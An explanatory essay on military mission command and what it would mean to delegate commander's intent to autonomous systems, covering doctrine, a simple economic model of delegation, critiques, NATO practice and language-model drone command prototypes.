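# Mission command and autonomous systems: trust, familiarity and the limits commanders set

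## What is mission command, and what would it mean to give it to a machine?

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The armed forces of the United States, Germany and Australia all teach some version of it. The main argument for it is that the subordinate often has better information. A captain at a river crossing sees things that a general forty kilometres away does not, and the situation has often changed by the time the captain has sent a report and received a new order.

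Armies developed mission command for people, and they are now buying machines that act without a person steering them. On 1 October 2026 the acting secretary of the US Army, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to create a command for autonomous systems, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026). His memo also prioritised fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, obstacle-clearing equipment and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that several Army corps will test whole autonomous units, including an artillery battery and an armoured reconnaissance company. An officer commanding such a company will have to decide how much to spell out and how much to leave open, as commanders already do with human subordinates under mission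 command.

### Command as against control

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army doctrine manual also known as ADP 6-0, distinguishes command from control, two words that soldiers tend to run together. Command is the authority a commander lawfully holds over subordinates through rank or assignment, along with responsibility for what they do. Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. In practice, this means gathering reports, keeping track of units and supplies, and coordinating the timing of people who cannot see each other. The Army regards command as more of an art and control as more of a science, because a staff can measure fuel and distances but not judgement.

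Mission command still allows detailed control where a task needs it. In a helicopter assault, for example, the flight and landing need precise timing, so the orders for them will be detailed, but the plan for the ground fighting afterwards can be much looser. However loose the plan, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. If a captain gives a lieutenant freedom and the lieutenant misuses it, the lieutenant answers to the captain, and the captain still answers for the result.

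The Army's own vocabulary once obscured this. From 2012 the Army used "mission command" for the philosophy, for a function of headquarters and for the computer systems that supported it, as Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The 2019 manual brought back "command and control" as the name of the general activity and kept "mission command" for one approach to it, which leaves decisions to subordinates where the situation allows.

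### An order that dictates and an order that explains

Suppose a brigade is pulling back through a town and needs until noon to get its vehicles out. A river runs along the eastern edge of the town, with one bridge. A company commander sends a lieutenant's platoon to the river, and might write the order like this:

> Leave at 0500 by the river road. Put one machine gun in the mill and the other behind the church wall. Hold the bridge until 1200.

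Or like this:

> The brigade needs until 1200 to get its vehicles out through the town. Keep the enemy from crossing the river before then. I expect them at the bridge. Do not blow it without asking me, and stay on the west bank.

At nine o'clock the lieutenant learns that enemy vehicles are heading for a ford two kilometres north, which nobody had marked on the map. Under the first order, the platoon must stay at a bridge that no longer matters to the enemy. Under the second, the lieutenant knows why the platoon is there and can send men to the ford.

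The German word for the first style is Befehlstaktik, or command tactics. According to a paper on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, such an order specifies the means, places, routes and times, and if events overtake it, the recipient has to report back and wait for a new one. Mission command requires the second style. That order is no vaguer than the first, and it contains limits, meaning bounds on the freedom the commander has delegated: a time, an area, and one decision (the demolition) that the commander has kept.

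Three terms describe the parts of the second order. Its opening sentences give the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. The U.S. Army advises that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember the intent, and that one longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, let his staff write his operation orders but drafted the intention himself.

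The order as a whole is a mission order. This technique for writing orders emphasises the result and leaves out how to achieve it, but still allows for any coordination the plan needs.

Disciplined initiative is action that a subordinate takes without new orders but within the commander's intent, as when the lieutenant sends men to the ford without waiting for permission. The Army treats it as a duty, and expects subordinates to follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they should then contact the commander and say what they propose. If they cannot get through, or the chance would pass while they tried, they should act and report when they can. Before acting, they should consider whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with other units, and whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose. If they are unsure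 whether to call or to act, the Army tells them to act, provided the action stays within the intent.

The manual's best example of an order that states its purpose is a letter of 4 April 1864 from Ulysses S. Grant to William T. Sherman, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, then push as far into enemy country as he could and damage its war resources. He declined to lay down a plan of campaign and said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way," but he asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent one on 10 April and explained the purpose as he understood it, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The reply matters as much as the order because it let Grant check that Sherman had understood him before the campaign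 depended on it.

### Where the idea came from

The German name for mission command is Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics", and its history is usually traced to Napoleon's defeat of the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. According to *Understanding mission command* (Sharpe and Creviston, 2015), Prussian officers reviewing their doctrine concluded that Napoleon had quickly passed his intentions and reasons down to his officers, and that the French had tolerated initiative from junior ones, which produced a pace that bewildered an army built on strict obedience. The Prussian field regulation of 1837 accordingly told officers who could not execute an order to act in line with the intention behind it. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, made this a general method. He held that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main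 force, and that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until he can no longer do all of it. The German regulations of 1888 codified his approach. The American version has more mixed origins, according to *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, 2025), with some American soldiers learning from Moltke and a later generation of generals looking to how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front.

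### The seven principles

The U.S. Army now rests mission command on seven principles:

- Competence. Commanders, subordinates and teams can do their jobs, and commanders keep assessing whether they can.
- Mutual trust. Each side is confident that it can rely on the other. Subordinates use their initiative more readily when they expect the commander to back them.
- Shared understanding. Everyone has a common picture of the situation and the purpose. They need not agree on the solution.
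- Commander's intent. The commander gives the purpose and the end state, clearly enough for people to act on them without further orders.
- Mission orders. Orders give the result to attain and leave the method open.
- Disciplined initiative. Subordinates act when the plan no longer suits the situation, and stay within the intent when they do.
- Risk acceptance. Commanders estimate risks, reduce what they can and deliberately accept the rest. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, where a commander risks the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

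Sharpe and Creviston list the six principles in the 2012 edition. The 2019 edition added competence, which the earlier edition had addressed but not under a separate heading. The change makes explicit that freedom of action requires someone able to use it.

The 2019 edition still appears to be the current one. War on the Rocks listed the same seven principles in March 2025. A table of Army manuals from the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, dated 20 March 2026, still gives 31 July 2019 as the date of ADP 6-0 (USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team, *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table*, 2026). The table is an unofficial draft for training, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it does include newer editions of several other manuals.

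The Army wrote the seven with people in mind, and it is an open question how many of them a machine could meet.

### Autonomous systems and the people who supervise them

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses among actions without a person directing each one. A supply boat that finds its own way round a wreck is autonomous, but a drone that an operator flies by joystick is not. Most autonomous systems need not involve shooting at anybody, and those the US Army wants to acquire include resupply watercraft as well as artillery.

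"Autonomous weapon system" is a narrower term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Selecting means choosing what to attack from whatever the sensors detect, and engaging means attacking it. A robot vehicle that drives itself but fires only when a soldier presses the trigger is an armed autonomous system, but not an autonomous weapon system. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so it covers a weapon that could select and engage targets on its own even while an operator is watching. US policy sets further conditions on these weapons.

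Software that only advises is different again. War on the Rocks imagines an infantry company in 2028 whose platoons have autonomous ground vehicles carrying sensors, mortars and attack drones. Algorithms in the same scene study the terrain and suggest where to fight, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue the orders. The vehicles occupy something like a subordinate's place. The algorithms are closer to a staff officer, and nobody has delegated a decision to them, at least on paper. (If the platoon leaders stop checking the suggestions, the difference gets thin.)

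People who write about autonomy usually distinguish three kinds of human supervision. A person is "in the loop" if they approve each action before the machine takes it, and "on the loop" if they watch the machine act and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody intervenes after activation.

These labels fit particular functions better than whole machines. One vehicle can choose its route with nobody intervening and still need a soldier's approval for every shot. The label also does not guarantee much about the quality of the supervision. An operator who oversees forty drones and has two seconds to veto an attack is formally on the loop but has little real control.

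Supervision also needs a working link. If the enemy jams the radio, a machine that needs approval for each action has to stop. A machine that normally runs under a watching operator will either stop or carry on unwatched, depending on what its designers chose. So nobody can supervise a machine just when a commander would most like a subordinate who can carry on alone. Lost communications are one of the circumstances in which the U.S. Army expects human subordinates to use their own judgement in pursuit of the intent.

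### What exactly the commander hands over

"Giving a machine freedom" can mean at least three things, which are easy to tell apart in the river example. Suppose the company commander has no platoon to spare and sends a reconnaissance drone instead, to get warning before the enemy gets across.

A commander can assign a task, such as watching a bridge until noon and reporting any vehicle that crosses. A fixed camera with the right software could do that much.

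The commander can also let the drone choose its method. The drone then picks its own route and height, and moves when smoke drifts across its view. This is already considerable freedom, and it fits the definition of an autonomous system. Someone still has to check that the methods available to the drone are acceptable, but the commander knows what counts as success and can test for it.

Then the enemy turns off towards the ford. The drone follows its order correctly and reports that nothing is crossing the bridge. To be useful, it would have to recognise that watching the bridge no longer serves the order's purpose. Judging when an order no longer fits the situation is the hard part to hand over to a machine.

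A commander who foresaw the ford could add a line to the order telling the drone to follow any vehicles that leave the road, but the drone would then be acting on the commander's judgement. The difficult cases are the ones nobody foresaw. In those, the subordinate needs to understand the purpose well enough to judge whether the order still serves it, and to have some sense of how departing from the order would affect everyone else. Another unit, for example, might already be watching the ford and relying on the drone to stay where it is. The subordinate can also make mistakes, either by abandoning a sound order because of a stray reading or by sticking to an order that no longer serves its purpose.

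Armies do not always entrust this judgement to people, either. The paper on The Forge argues that a German subordinate may disregard guidance that he judges inconsistent with the situation. Australian practice, which borrowed mission command in the 1990s, lets subordinates choose their method but gives them no leeway to vary or ignore the order. The paper concludes that few Australians really practise Auftragstaktik. This is one critic's view of his own side, and an Australian officer might well dispute it. Still, it shows that a commander can let subordinates choose their method without letting them judge whether the order fits the situation. A commander who set the same limit on a machine would be treating it as some armies arguably treat lieutenants.

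Wording the task more broadly avoids the problem up to a point. If the order to the drone is "warn me of any crossing of the river", then flying to the ford is only a choice of method, and the order still fits. But the broader task permits a wider range of behaviour, all of which somebody has to be willing to accept, and it can also stop fitting. The brigade might change its route and leave by the north road, so that the river no longer matters. However broadly the task is worded, the subordinate, or somebody on its behalf, still has to notice when the purpose has changed.

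## How do commanders decide how much freedom to give a junior leader?

The company commander at the river could have told the lieutenant where to put each machine gun, or said only that the brigade needed until noon. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) describes a spectrum from mission command to prescriptive command, where the commander gives detailed orders and expects strict compliance. No commander works purely at either end. The right place on the spectrum depends on the mission, the enemy and "perhaps most of all the qualities of our people."

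### The factors, and which way they point

The U.S. Army tells commanders to allow subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits. To judge how much that is, commanders look at the mission, the enemy, the terrain and weather, the available troops, the time and the civilians nearby, and then at a further list of considerations. The main ones, together with how predictable the situation is, point roughly as follows:

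| Factor | Closer control when | More freedom when |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | events are likely to follow the plan | the situation changes faster than reports can travel |
| Training | the unit is still learning the task | the unit can already do it to standard |
| Cohesion | people are new to each other | people have worked together for some time |
| Trust | the commander has not seen the subordinate's judgement tested | the subordinate has shown competence and judgement |
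| Shared understanding | subordinates know their task but little else | subordinates know the purpose and what their neighbours are doing |
| Rules of engagement | the rules are restrictive | the rules are permissive |
| Legal and ethical ambiguity | it is unclear what the law or ethics allow | the right course is plain |
| Synchronisation | several units must act at the same moment | units can act separately |
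| Constraints from above | a higher headquarters has reserved the decision | the higher headquarters has passed it down |

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when troops may use force and against whom. When they are restrictive, it is usually because one wrong shot could do damage far beyond the local fight, so senior officers want a say before anyone fires. But a lieutenant can obey a restrictive rule that is clear, such as "do not fire across the border", without a colonel on the radio. Closer supervision matters more when the rule is open to interpretation.

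Synchronisation is the easiest factor to see in practice. The Army's examples of tightly controlled operations include breaching an obstacle and crossing a river with a large force, where engineers, tanks and artillery have to arrive in the right order. Its examples of loosely controlled operations are a pursuit and an advance to find the enemy. Junior leaders in those operations find unplanned opportunities, and lose them if they have to follow a detailed timetable.

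Some factors can justify either more control or more freedom. A strong enemy makes mistakes more dangerous, which is a reason for control. But that enemy may also jam the radios and upset the plan within an hour, leaving a lieutenant who waits for instructions in trouble. The Army does not weight the factors and treats the choice as part of the art of command. It also expects commanders to keep revising their choice, since one operation may need tight control in the morning and very little by the afternoon.

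Trust is more complicated than the table suggests. Bonner (2020), writing in *MSCoE Sends* as the general in charge of the Army's Fort Leonard Wood, gives the usual view that a unit new to a mission may need more guidance than an experienced one. But in a large war, units change hands quickly, and a captain may receive an unfamiliar platoon an hour before an attack. The Army tells commanders in that position to assume a basic level of competence. They can do so because the platoon has attended the same schools and learned the same doctrine, which partly makes up for not knowing each other.

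Training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding also differ from factors such as terrain because the commander can build them beforehand. A commander who has spent the winter training with the lieutenants can give them more freedom, so the choice of control level partly reflects decisions made months earlier.

The Australian doctrine's main example of a commander mixing the two styles is the battle of Hamel in 1918, fought under John Monash, who commanded the Australian corps in France. Monash wanted tanks to lead the attack, but his subordinates preferred infantry behind a creeping artillery barrage, with tanks in support. He thought either would work and gave way, partly because people try harder with a plan of their own. Once they had settled the plan, he became strict, because infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft had to work together in a new way and he had seen tanks and infantry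 fight without proper coordination in Flanders the year before. He visited battalion commanders three levels below him to check that they understood their parts, and during the battle he insisted on one plan. The corps took its objectives in 93 minutes. Monash gave his subordinates freedom in choosing the plan but controlled its execution closely, though one success cannot show that this was the best mixture.

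### The tools that set the level

The most familiar way for a commander to limit a junior leader's freedom in an order is to draw lines on a map. A boundary separates one unit's ground from the next. Within it, a lieutenant can usually move without asking, but must talk to the neighbouring units before crossing it, because they may mistake the platoon for the enemy. A phase line runs across the direction of movement, and troops may have to report crossing it or get permission first.

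Lines on the map can also help a subordinate depart from the plan. The Army advises commanders to include enough checkpoints and phase lines to give junior leaders common references when they have to deviate from the order. A lieutenant who radios "moving from checkpoint four to the ford" has told every neighbouring unit where to expect the platoon. An article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) objects to the common belief among junior leaders that mission command means removing as many controls as possible. The lieutenant's example supports that objection, because he would have more trouble using his freedom without the checkpoint.

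Commanders can also use reports. The Australian Defence Force says the frequency of checks should depend on the team's experience, the mission's importance and how quickly the situation is changing. It lists verification as the eighth principle of mission command, and the other seven match the American ones. Before the operation, verification is a backbrief, in which the subordinate explains the task back to the commander, much as Sherman did for Grant. During the operation, it means regular reports. The Defence Force warns that if these fail, there will be two battles, the real one and the mythical one that the commander thinks the subordinate is fighting.

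Reports also reveal risks that have grown gradually. In an example from the same doctrine, a headquarters keeps borrowing parts of a unit with a low-priority mission until the unit can no longer do its job. Each loan looks reasonable, and the headquarters is unlikely to notice when they add up to too much, so the subordinate has to tell it.

Commanders use decision points to prepare for choices they can foresee. *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* (2013), a post on From the Green Notebook, a blog for military practitioners, defines a decision point as an event, area, line or point on the battlefield where a tactical decision is required. It marks when a decision is needed without dictating what to decide, and the commander still has to settle who decides. *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022), on the same blog, recommends that the staff look for triggers the commander is willing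 to delegate, given the risk. At the river, the commander might let the lieutenant move one section as soon as vehicles appear at the ford, but ask for a call before the whole platoon leaves the bridge. Delegating triggers in this way speeds up the response only to events that somebody foresaw.

Finally, the commander can withhold authority over particular decisions, as the one at the river did with the demolition of the bridge. The Army expects commanders to identify the decisions that are theirs alone. The Australian Defence Force asks who owns a given risk. If a junior leader owns it and the commander keeps the decision anyway, the junior leader concludes that the commander does not trust him, becomes unsure what he may risk, and turns cautious. If a higher commander owns it, the decision should go to that commander.

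When a commander reserves a decision, the junior leader needs a working radio to ask for permission. If the lieutenant has been told not to blow the bridge without asking, and cannot reach the company commander when enemy tanks approach at ten to twelve, the lieutenant has to leave the bridge standing. The commander may want exactly that, but it is better to decide so when writing the order.

### A simple model of delegation

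A commander still has to weigh a subordinate's better view of the ground against their worse judgement, and economists have a simple model of that trade-off. Bengt Holmström set out the general problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis, and Wouter Dessein developed it in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). They had firms in mind, but the same structure applies to military command.

Suppose a lieutenant has to set up a roadblock somewhere along a road that runs north from a company's position. The best spot depends on details that only someone on the road can see. The penalty for a bad choice is the square of the distance, in kilometres, between the chosen spot and the best one, so a miss of two kilometres has a penalty of 4 and a miss of three has a penalty of 9.

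If the commander decides from headquarters, the sensible choice is the average of the places where the best spot might be. The expected loss, measured as the squared distance from the best spot, is then the variance σ², where σ (the standard deviation) measures how widely the possible spots are spread.

The lieutenant can see the best spot. But he is eager, and always goes b kilometres too far forward. His cost is b² every time. The commander should therefore delegate when

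b² < σ².

With σ = 3 and b = 1, the average loss is 9 if the commander decides and 1 if the lieutenant does, so delegating is much better. The losses are equal when b = 3. The lieutenant can judge things differently from the commander and still be the better one to decide, as long as his error is smaller than the one the commander makes by not being there.

Small additions to the model account for several of the Army's factors. A poorly trained lieutenant may misread the ground as well as being too eager. If his misreadings average zero with a standard deviation of 2, they add 4 to the expected loss from delegating, raising it to 5. That is still lower than the expected loss of 9 when the commander decides from headquarters. But if a drone feed cuts the commander's uncertainty from 3 to 2, the expected loss from deciding at headquarters falls to 4, and the commander should keep the decision.

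Trust depends on what the commander knows about b. Suppose the lieutenant is a stranger, and officers like him overshoot by one kilometre on average, with a standard deviation of three kilometres. The expected loss from delegating to him is then 1² + 3² = 10, compared with 9 from deciding blind. This lieutenant may be excellent, but the commander can't know that yet, and that uncertainty alone is enough to make closer control reasonable.

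Dessein compared delegation with an arrangement in which the lieutenant reports what he sees and the commander decides. An eager lieutenant who knows that the commander will pull him back has a reason to describe the best spot as further north than it is. The commander knows this too, so only vague reports are believable. Suppose the best spot is equally likely to lie anywhere on a stretch of about 10.4 kilometres, which makes σ equal to 3. With b = 1, the most the commander can reliably learn from a report is whether the spot is "near" or "far", and the expected loss is 3.25. That is better than deciding blind but worse than delegating. Dessein found that, in general, delegation works better than this kind of reporting as long as the subordinate's bias is not too large compared with the commander's uncertainty.

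The result assumes that the lieutenant slants his reports. If an honest lieutenant could describe everything instantly, the commander would have no uncertainty and would lose nothing by keeping control. When people are honest, the only reasons to delegate are that reports take time and leave things out. Both are serious problems in battle, but better communications can reduce them.

Holmström treated delegation as a choice of bounds, inside which the subordinate decides freely. The bounds matter a lot when a lieutenant has poor judgement. On the same stretch of road with b = 3, plain delegation and deciding blind both have an expected loss of 9. If the commander forbids the lieutenant to go beyond 7.4 kilometres, the expected loss from delegating falls to about 5.5. The limit stops the lieutenant where his eagerness would do most harm, and short of it the commander still benefits from what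 he sees. A commander can therefore reasonably give limited freedom to someone who could not be trusted with full freedom.

Squaring the distance leaves out a good deal, above all rare disasters. The model assigns the same loss to going a kilometre too far whether the lieutenant ends up in an empty field or on the wrong side of a border. If the good lieutenant with b = 1 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of overshooting into a clash with a neutral country, and that clash adds a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, the expected loss from delegating rises from 1 to 11, and the commander should now keep the decision. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss rises only to 2, and delegating is again the better choice.

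A commander can hardly tell those two lieutenants apart by watching them. The one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster in each exercise would get through fifty exercises without incident about 60 per cent of the time. Often the sensible response is to withhold the one dangerous decision and leave the lieutenant free to make the rest. But a commander who cannot see the road might order the platoon into a minefield, so the risk of withholding a decision has to be weighed against the risk of delegating it.

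The model also leaves out how one decision affects later ones. A lieutenant who chooses a bad spot for the roadblock in an exercise may choose better next time, but won't improve without ever getting to choose. The model also doesn't include the other units that were counting on the roadblock being where the plan put it.

### Does doctrine assume the answer?

In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Andrew Hill, then a professor at the US Army War College, and Heath Niemi, then an Army colonel, argue that mission command starts with a preference for decentralised decisions but gives officers no way to work out where control should lie. They think American officers ask how to command while delegating as much as possible, when they should ask how to command given the situation.

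Hill and Niemi first dispute the claim in doctrine that the pattern of military history favours mission command. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on holding formation, and could not have worked if small groups inside them had made their own decisions. In the early age of the musket, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus won battles by controlling tactical formations more tightly to mass their fire. Hill and Niemi conclude that both mission command and tighter control can work, depending on the technology and on what the enemy does.

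They are also sceptical about the value of speed. George Custer decided quickly and on his own authority at the Little Bighorn, and his command was destroyed. Fabius Maximus saved Rome from Hannibal by dragging out the war.

Hill and Niemi's main argument depends on a distinction between situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, and situational understanding, which is knowing why and what to do about it. Awareness used to be scarce, and usually only the commander on the spot had enough of it. Sensors and communications are making it plentiful. Understanding remains rare, and they see no reason to expect it in every junior officer. In the delegation model's terms, they argue that σ is shrinking for commanders at headquarters, while subordinates' errors are larger and more varied than doctrine suggests.

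Their alternative, "flexive command", aims to give each decision to the person who understands it best and can still decide in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Control moves up when strategic risk is high, problems are complex, learning is costly or the total number of operations is small. It moves down when units have to adapt, decisions must be fast, communications are poor, many operations are under way, or reports leave out much of what matters locally. Officers should ask how fast decisions arise and whether anyone can change that pace, how complex the problems are, how costly it is to communicate, and what the strategic and political consequences of failure would be.

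Two of their examples show how the answers can differ. The Apollo 13 astronauts needed help from engineers on the ground to work out how to build an air filter. In Normandy, a soldier thought of fitting metal prongs to Sherman tanks so that they could break through the hedgerows. His local commander let him try it, it worked, and the modification spread after General Omar Bradley heard of it. Many people could try things in Normandy, where a failed attempt would do little harm, whereas the single crew of Apollo 13 had only one chance.

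Hill and Niemi expect autonomous systems to move any meaningful human control further up the chain of command. They think the machines would coordinate with one another too fast for a junior officer to intervene usefully.

The Army's 2019 manual, published two years after Hill and Niemi's article, partly answers the objection. Under the manual, commanders should delegate only where the situation allows, and it lists factors to help them decide. It also contrasts a river crossing with a pursuit to show that the right level of control varies. But Hill and Niemi are right that doctrine has a default. The manual's general rule is still to give the greatest freedom that risk allows, and the Australian Defence Force openly states a "bias" towards mission command.

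There is a decent case for giving junior leaders some freedom by default, because they cannot start using their judgement on the day the radios fail if nobody has let them use it before. A commander who always gave the decision to the best-informed person might choose correctly each time and still leave lieutenants with no experience of making decisions. In a January 1941 letter quoted in the Australian doctrine, Admiral Ernest King of the US Navy complained of too much detail in orders and warned that subordinates used to such orders would be afraid to act when active operations came. The US Army likewise wants commanders to practise mission command in barracks and in training.

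Delegating by default also guards against commanders overestimating how well they understand a situation. Hill and Niemi describe senior commanders who increasingly feel present everywhere and aware of everything, a feeling they think is partly justified by real improvements in technology. An officer with six live video feeds who asks who understands the situation best will often answer "I do", and will sometimes be wrong. Hill and Niemi admit that flexive command offers few simple prescriptions. Their questions work better as a check on the preference for delegation than as a replacement for it, and they matter most when a local mistake could have enormous consequences. Their example is the naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, where they think a local commander would have been naive to expect a free hand.

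### What armies do in practice

Armies that teach mission command do not always practise it. Shortly before the 2019 manual came out, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis. He said that for some of them, mission command in practice differed significantly from what it should be. This is one general's impression, and he gave it in support of a new manual, but generals do not usually volunteer this kind of criticism of official doctrine.

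The two complaints have different remedies. A clearer manual can help with confusion, and the 2019 edition tried to provide one. But soldiers who think their commanders are insincere are judging by how those commanders act. If a captain hears every week that the Army wants initiative but has to ask permission to change a training timetable, he will conclude that the Army doesn't mean it.

The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) uses a framework by the scholar Eitan Shamir to explain how such a gap arises. An army that borrows mission command interprets it first, so its doctrine differs from the original. Its institutions then pull daily practice away from that doctrine. The article adds a gap in trust, which can occur within a unit or between soldiers and the institution. For example, a lieutenant might trust the captain completely and still suspect that the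 Army will punish an honest mistake.

In 2022, NATO revised its main joint doctrine and made mission command, previously one important component, its overarching philosophy of command. For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about what happened next. They found that NATO commanders lack some of the mechanisms that researchers consider effective for establishing mission command in a national force. They recommend that commanders make sure people read and discuss the doctrine, arrange training that encourages prudent risk-taking, and use simple language. The first recommendation suggests that some people may not be reading or discussing the doctrine. The interviews covered only senior leaders, and more junior officers in the same headquarters might describe the problem differently.

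Each NATO country trains its own officers, so a NATO commander cannot assume that they all understand doctrine and planning in the same way (Sjøgren, 2025, *Entering the war machine*). René Ochs (2020), in *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units*, found that NATO members also understand and apply mission command differently, and that this influences how willing superiors are to hand over trust and responsibility.

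It is harder to say which countries practise mission command best. Berntsen writes in a Norwegian master's thesis that Norway's military has mostly achieved it in practice and that the US Army has struggled to. This is background to his study, so it is weak evidence for a ranking. Smaller armies have difficulties too. Nilsson interviewed Swedish Army officers and found that they also saw obstacles to practising mission command.

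In a multinational headquarters, officers can interpret the same order differently without anyone noticing. If a colonel tells two majors from different countries to reach the river however they see fit, one may choose a route while the other may skip the river because the enemy has gone elsewhere. Both believe they are following the order, and the colonel may learn of the difference only when one of them doesn't arrive.

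## Can a machine act on a commander's intent?

Robert Bunker, a security scholar at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, asked in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) which of the Army's seven principles of mission command could hold for an armed robot. He started from the view that mission command is only for people commanding people. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues agreed with him about trust but changed his four "yes and no" answers to "yes".

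| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | no | no |
| Shared understanding | mixed | yes, in the sense that the commander can have confidence in how the machine functions |
| Commander's intent | mixed | yes |
| Mission orders | mixed | yes |
| Disciplined initiative | mixed | yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | yes | yes |
| Competence | yes | not assessed |

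### Do the verdicts hold up?

According to Viher's (2020) review of the paper, Bunker rejects mutual trust because he regards it as an emotion that grows out of shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a vehicle cannot trust its commander, but think the commander's confidence in the vehicle may be enough. That seems right but incomplete. A machine has no career to protect, so it will not hesitate to act for fear of blame, as a lieutenant might. But a lieutenant's doubts can be useful. If he suspects that the captain hasn't heard about the ford, he will call and ask, whereas a machine will do so only if somebody has built in that check.

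Bunker argues that machines can be competent and accept risk because algorithms can handle both without emotion. But his evidence of competence is narrower than that claim, since it comes from computers beating people at chess, go and poker, where the rules define the possible moves and how to win. Viher adds that people in war sometimes find a way out of positions that would be lost according to game theory.

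Machines also seem less able to accept risk than they first appear. A machine can estimate the chance of losing a vehicle, but under the Army's principle somebody then has to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is more hopeful than Bunker and thinks the principles are a good framework for employing these weapons. He expects that with fewer soldiers in danger, commanders will worry mostly about escalation and harm to civilians. These risks are much harder to quantify than fuel or engine trouble.

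Bunker thought a machine could share a logical understanding of a problem, but that the moral side would mean nothing to it. He thought it could handle intent, orders and initiative where somebody could define the problem mathematically, but would do worse than a person as the situation became more complex.

A plain "yes" is premature on the evidence Hepworth and colleagues offer. They base their upgrades on recent advances in AI, a literature review and a fictional vignette about an evacuation vehicle. The vignette is useful, but the vehicle succeeds because they wrote it that way. They also concede that researchers have measured only the human side of shared understanding, and have not measured, formalised or even defined the machine's.

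Bunker's reasons are also dated. Researchers are now building drone software that accepts a mission in ordinary sentences, so a person no longer has to set out the whole problem in mathematical form first. Much of the difficulty still lies in turning those sentences into actions.

### From a sentence to an action

In the vignette, a munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. The enemy's air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander decides to send him to the field hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slower one under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that might exhaust the vehicle's energy. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to "prioritise concealment over speed". The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above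 the normal limit. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

To carry this out, the software needs at least four things from the order.

The commander's goal has to become a condition the software can test, such as "the casualty is with the surgical team". The real purpose is to save his life, but the vehicle can't check that on arrival.

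Constraints rule out some ways of reaching the goal. The main constraint here is the limit on exposure, so somebody must also have decided how to measure exposure.

Priorities settle what to do when two good things conflict, and they are easy to get wrong. Suppose the planned route takes 40 minutes, of which the vehicle spends 10 in view of enemy drones. Another route cuts the time in view to 9 minutes but takes 70. If "prioritise concealment" means that speed only breaks ties, the vehicle should take the 70-minute route and let a badly wounded man wait another half an hour to save one minute of exposure. The commander probably meant something closer to a weighting. If a minute in view counts as much as three minutes of driving, the vehicle should choose the route with the smallest value of

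3 × (minutes in view) + (total minutes).

The planned route scores 3 × 10 + 40 = 70 and the other scores 3 × 9 + 70 = 97, so the vehicle keeps to the plan. Both readings fit the commander's words. Few officers could say offhand whether the weight should be three or five. That is a good reason to let the commander choose between actual routes with estimated times and risks, as the vignette does.

Finally, the software needs conditions for reporting and for stopping. The 5 per cent rule is a condition for reporting, but the order doesn't specify whether the vehicle should wait for an answer, or when it should abandon its task, for example if the enemy reaches the hospital first. The designers have to supply any conditions the commander leaves out.

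Existing prototypes differ in how much of this they leave to the software. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a cautious one. It converts a spoken order into an action, the drone or team that should perform it, any details such as a location, and a score for the model's confidence in its interpretation. The action must come from a list of 13, including "inspect", "survey" and "abort". The software labels an unclear order "unknown" and rejects one that the drone can't perform at the time, such as landing when it isn't flying. These restrictions prevent many misunderstandings, but an officer couldn't use the system to explain why the mission matters.

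The system in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) leaves more to the software. A user states an objective, such as sending every available drone to an area to collect data from sensors on the ground. A language model infers more detailed objectives and constraints, then sends the drones instructions in a repeated cycle of reasoning and action. The designers add standing rules, such as a minimum distance between drones. The model fills in what the user left unsaid, as a good subordinate does, but it may misinterpret what the user wanted.

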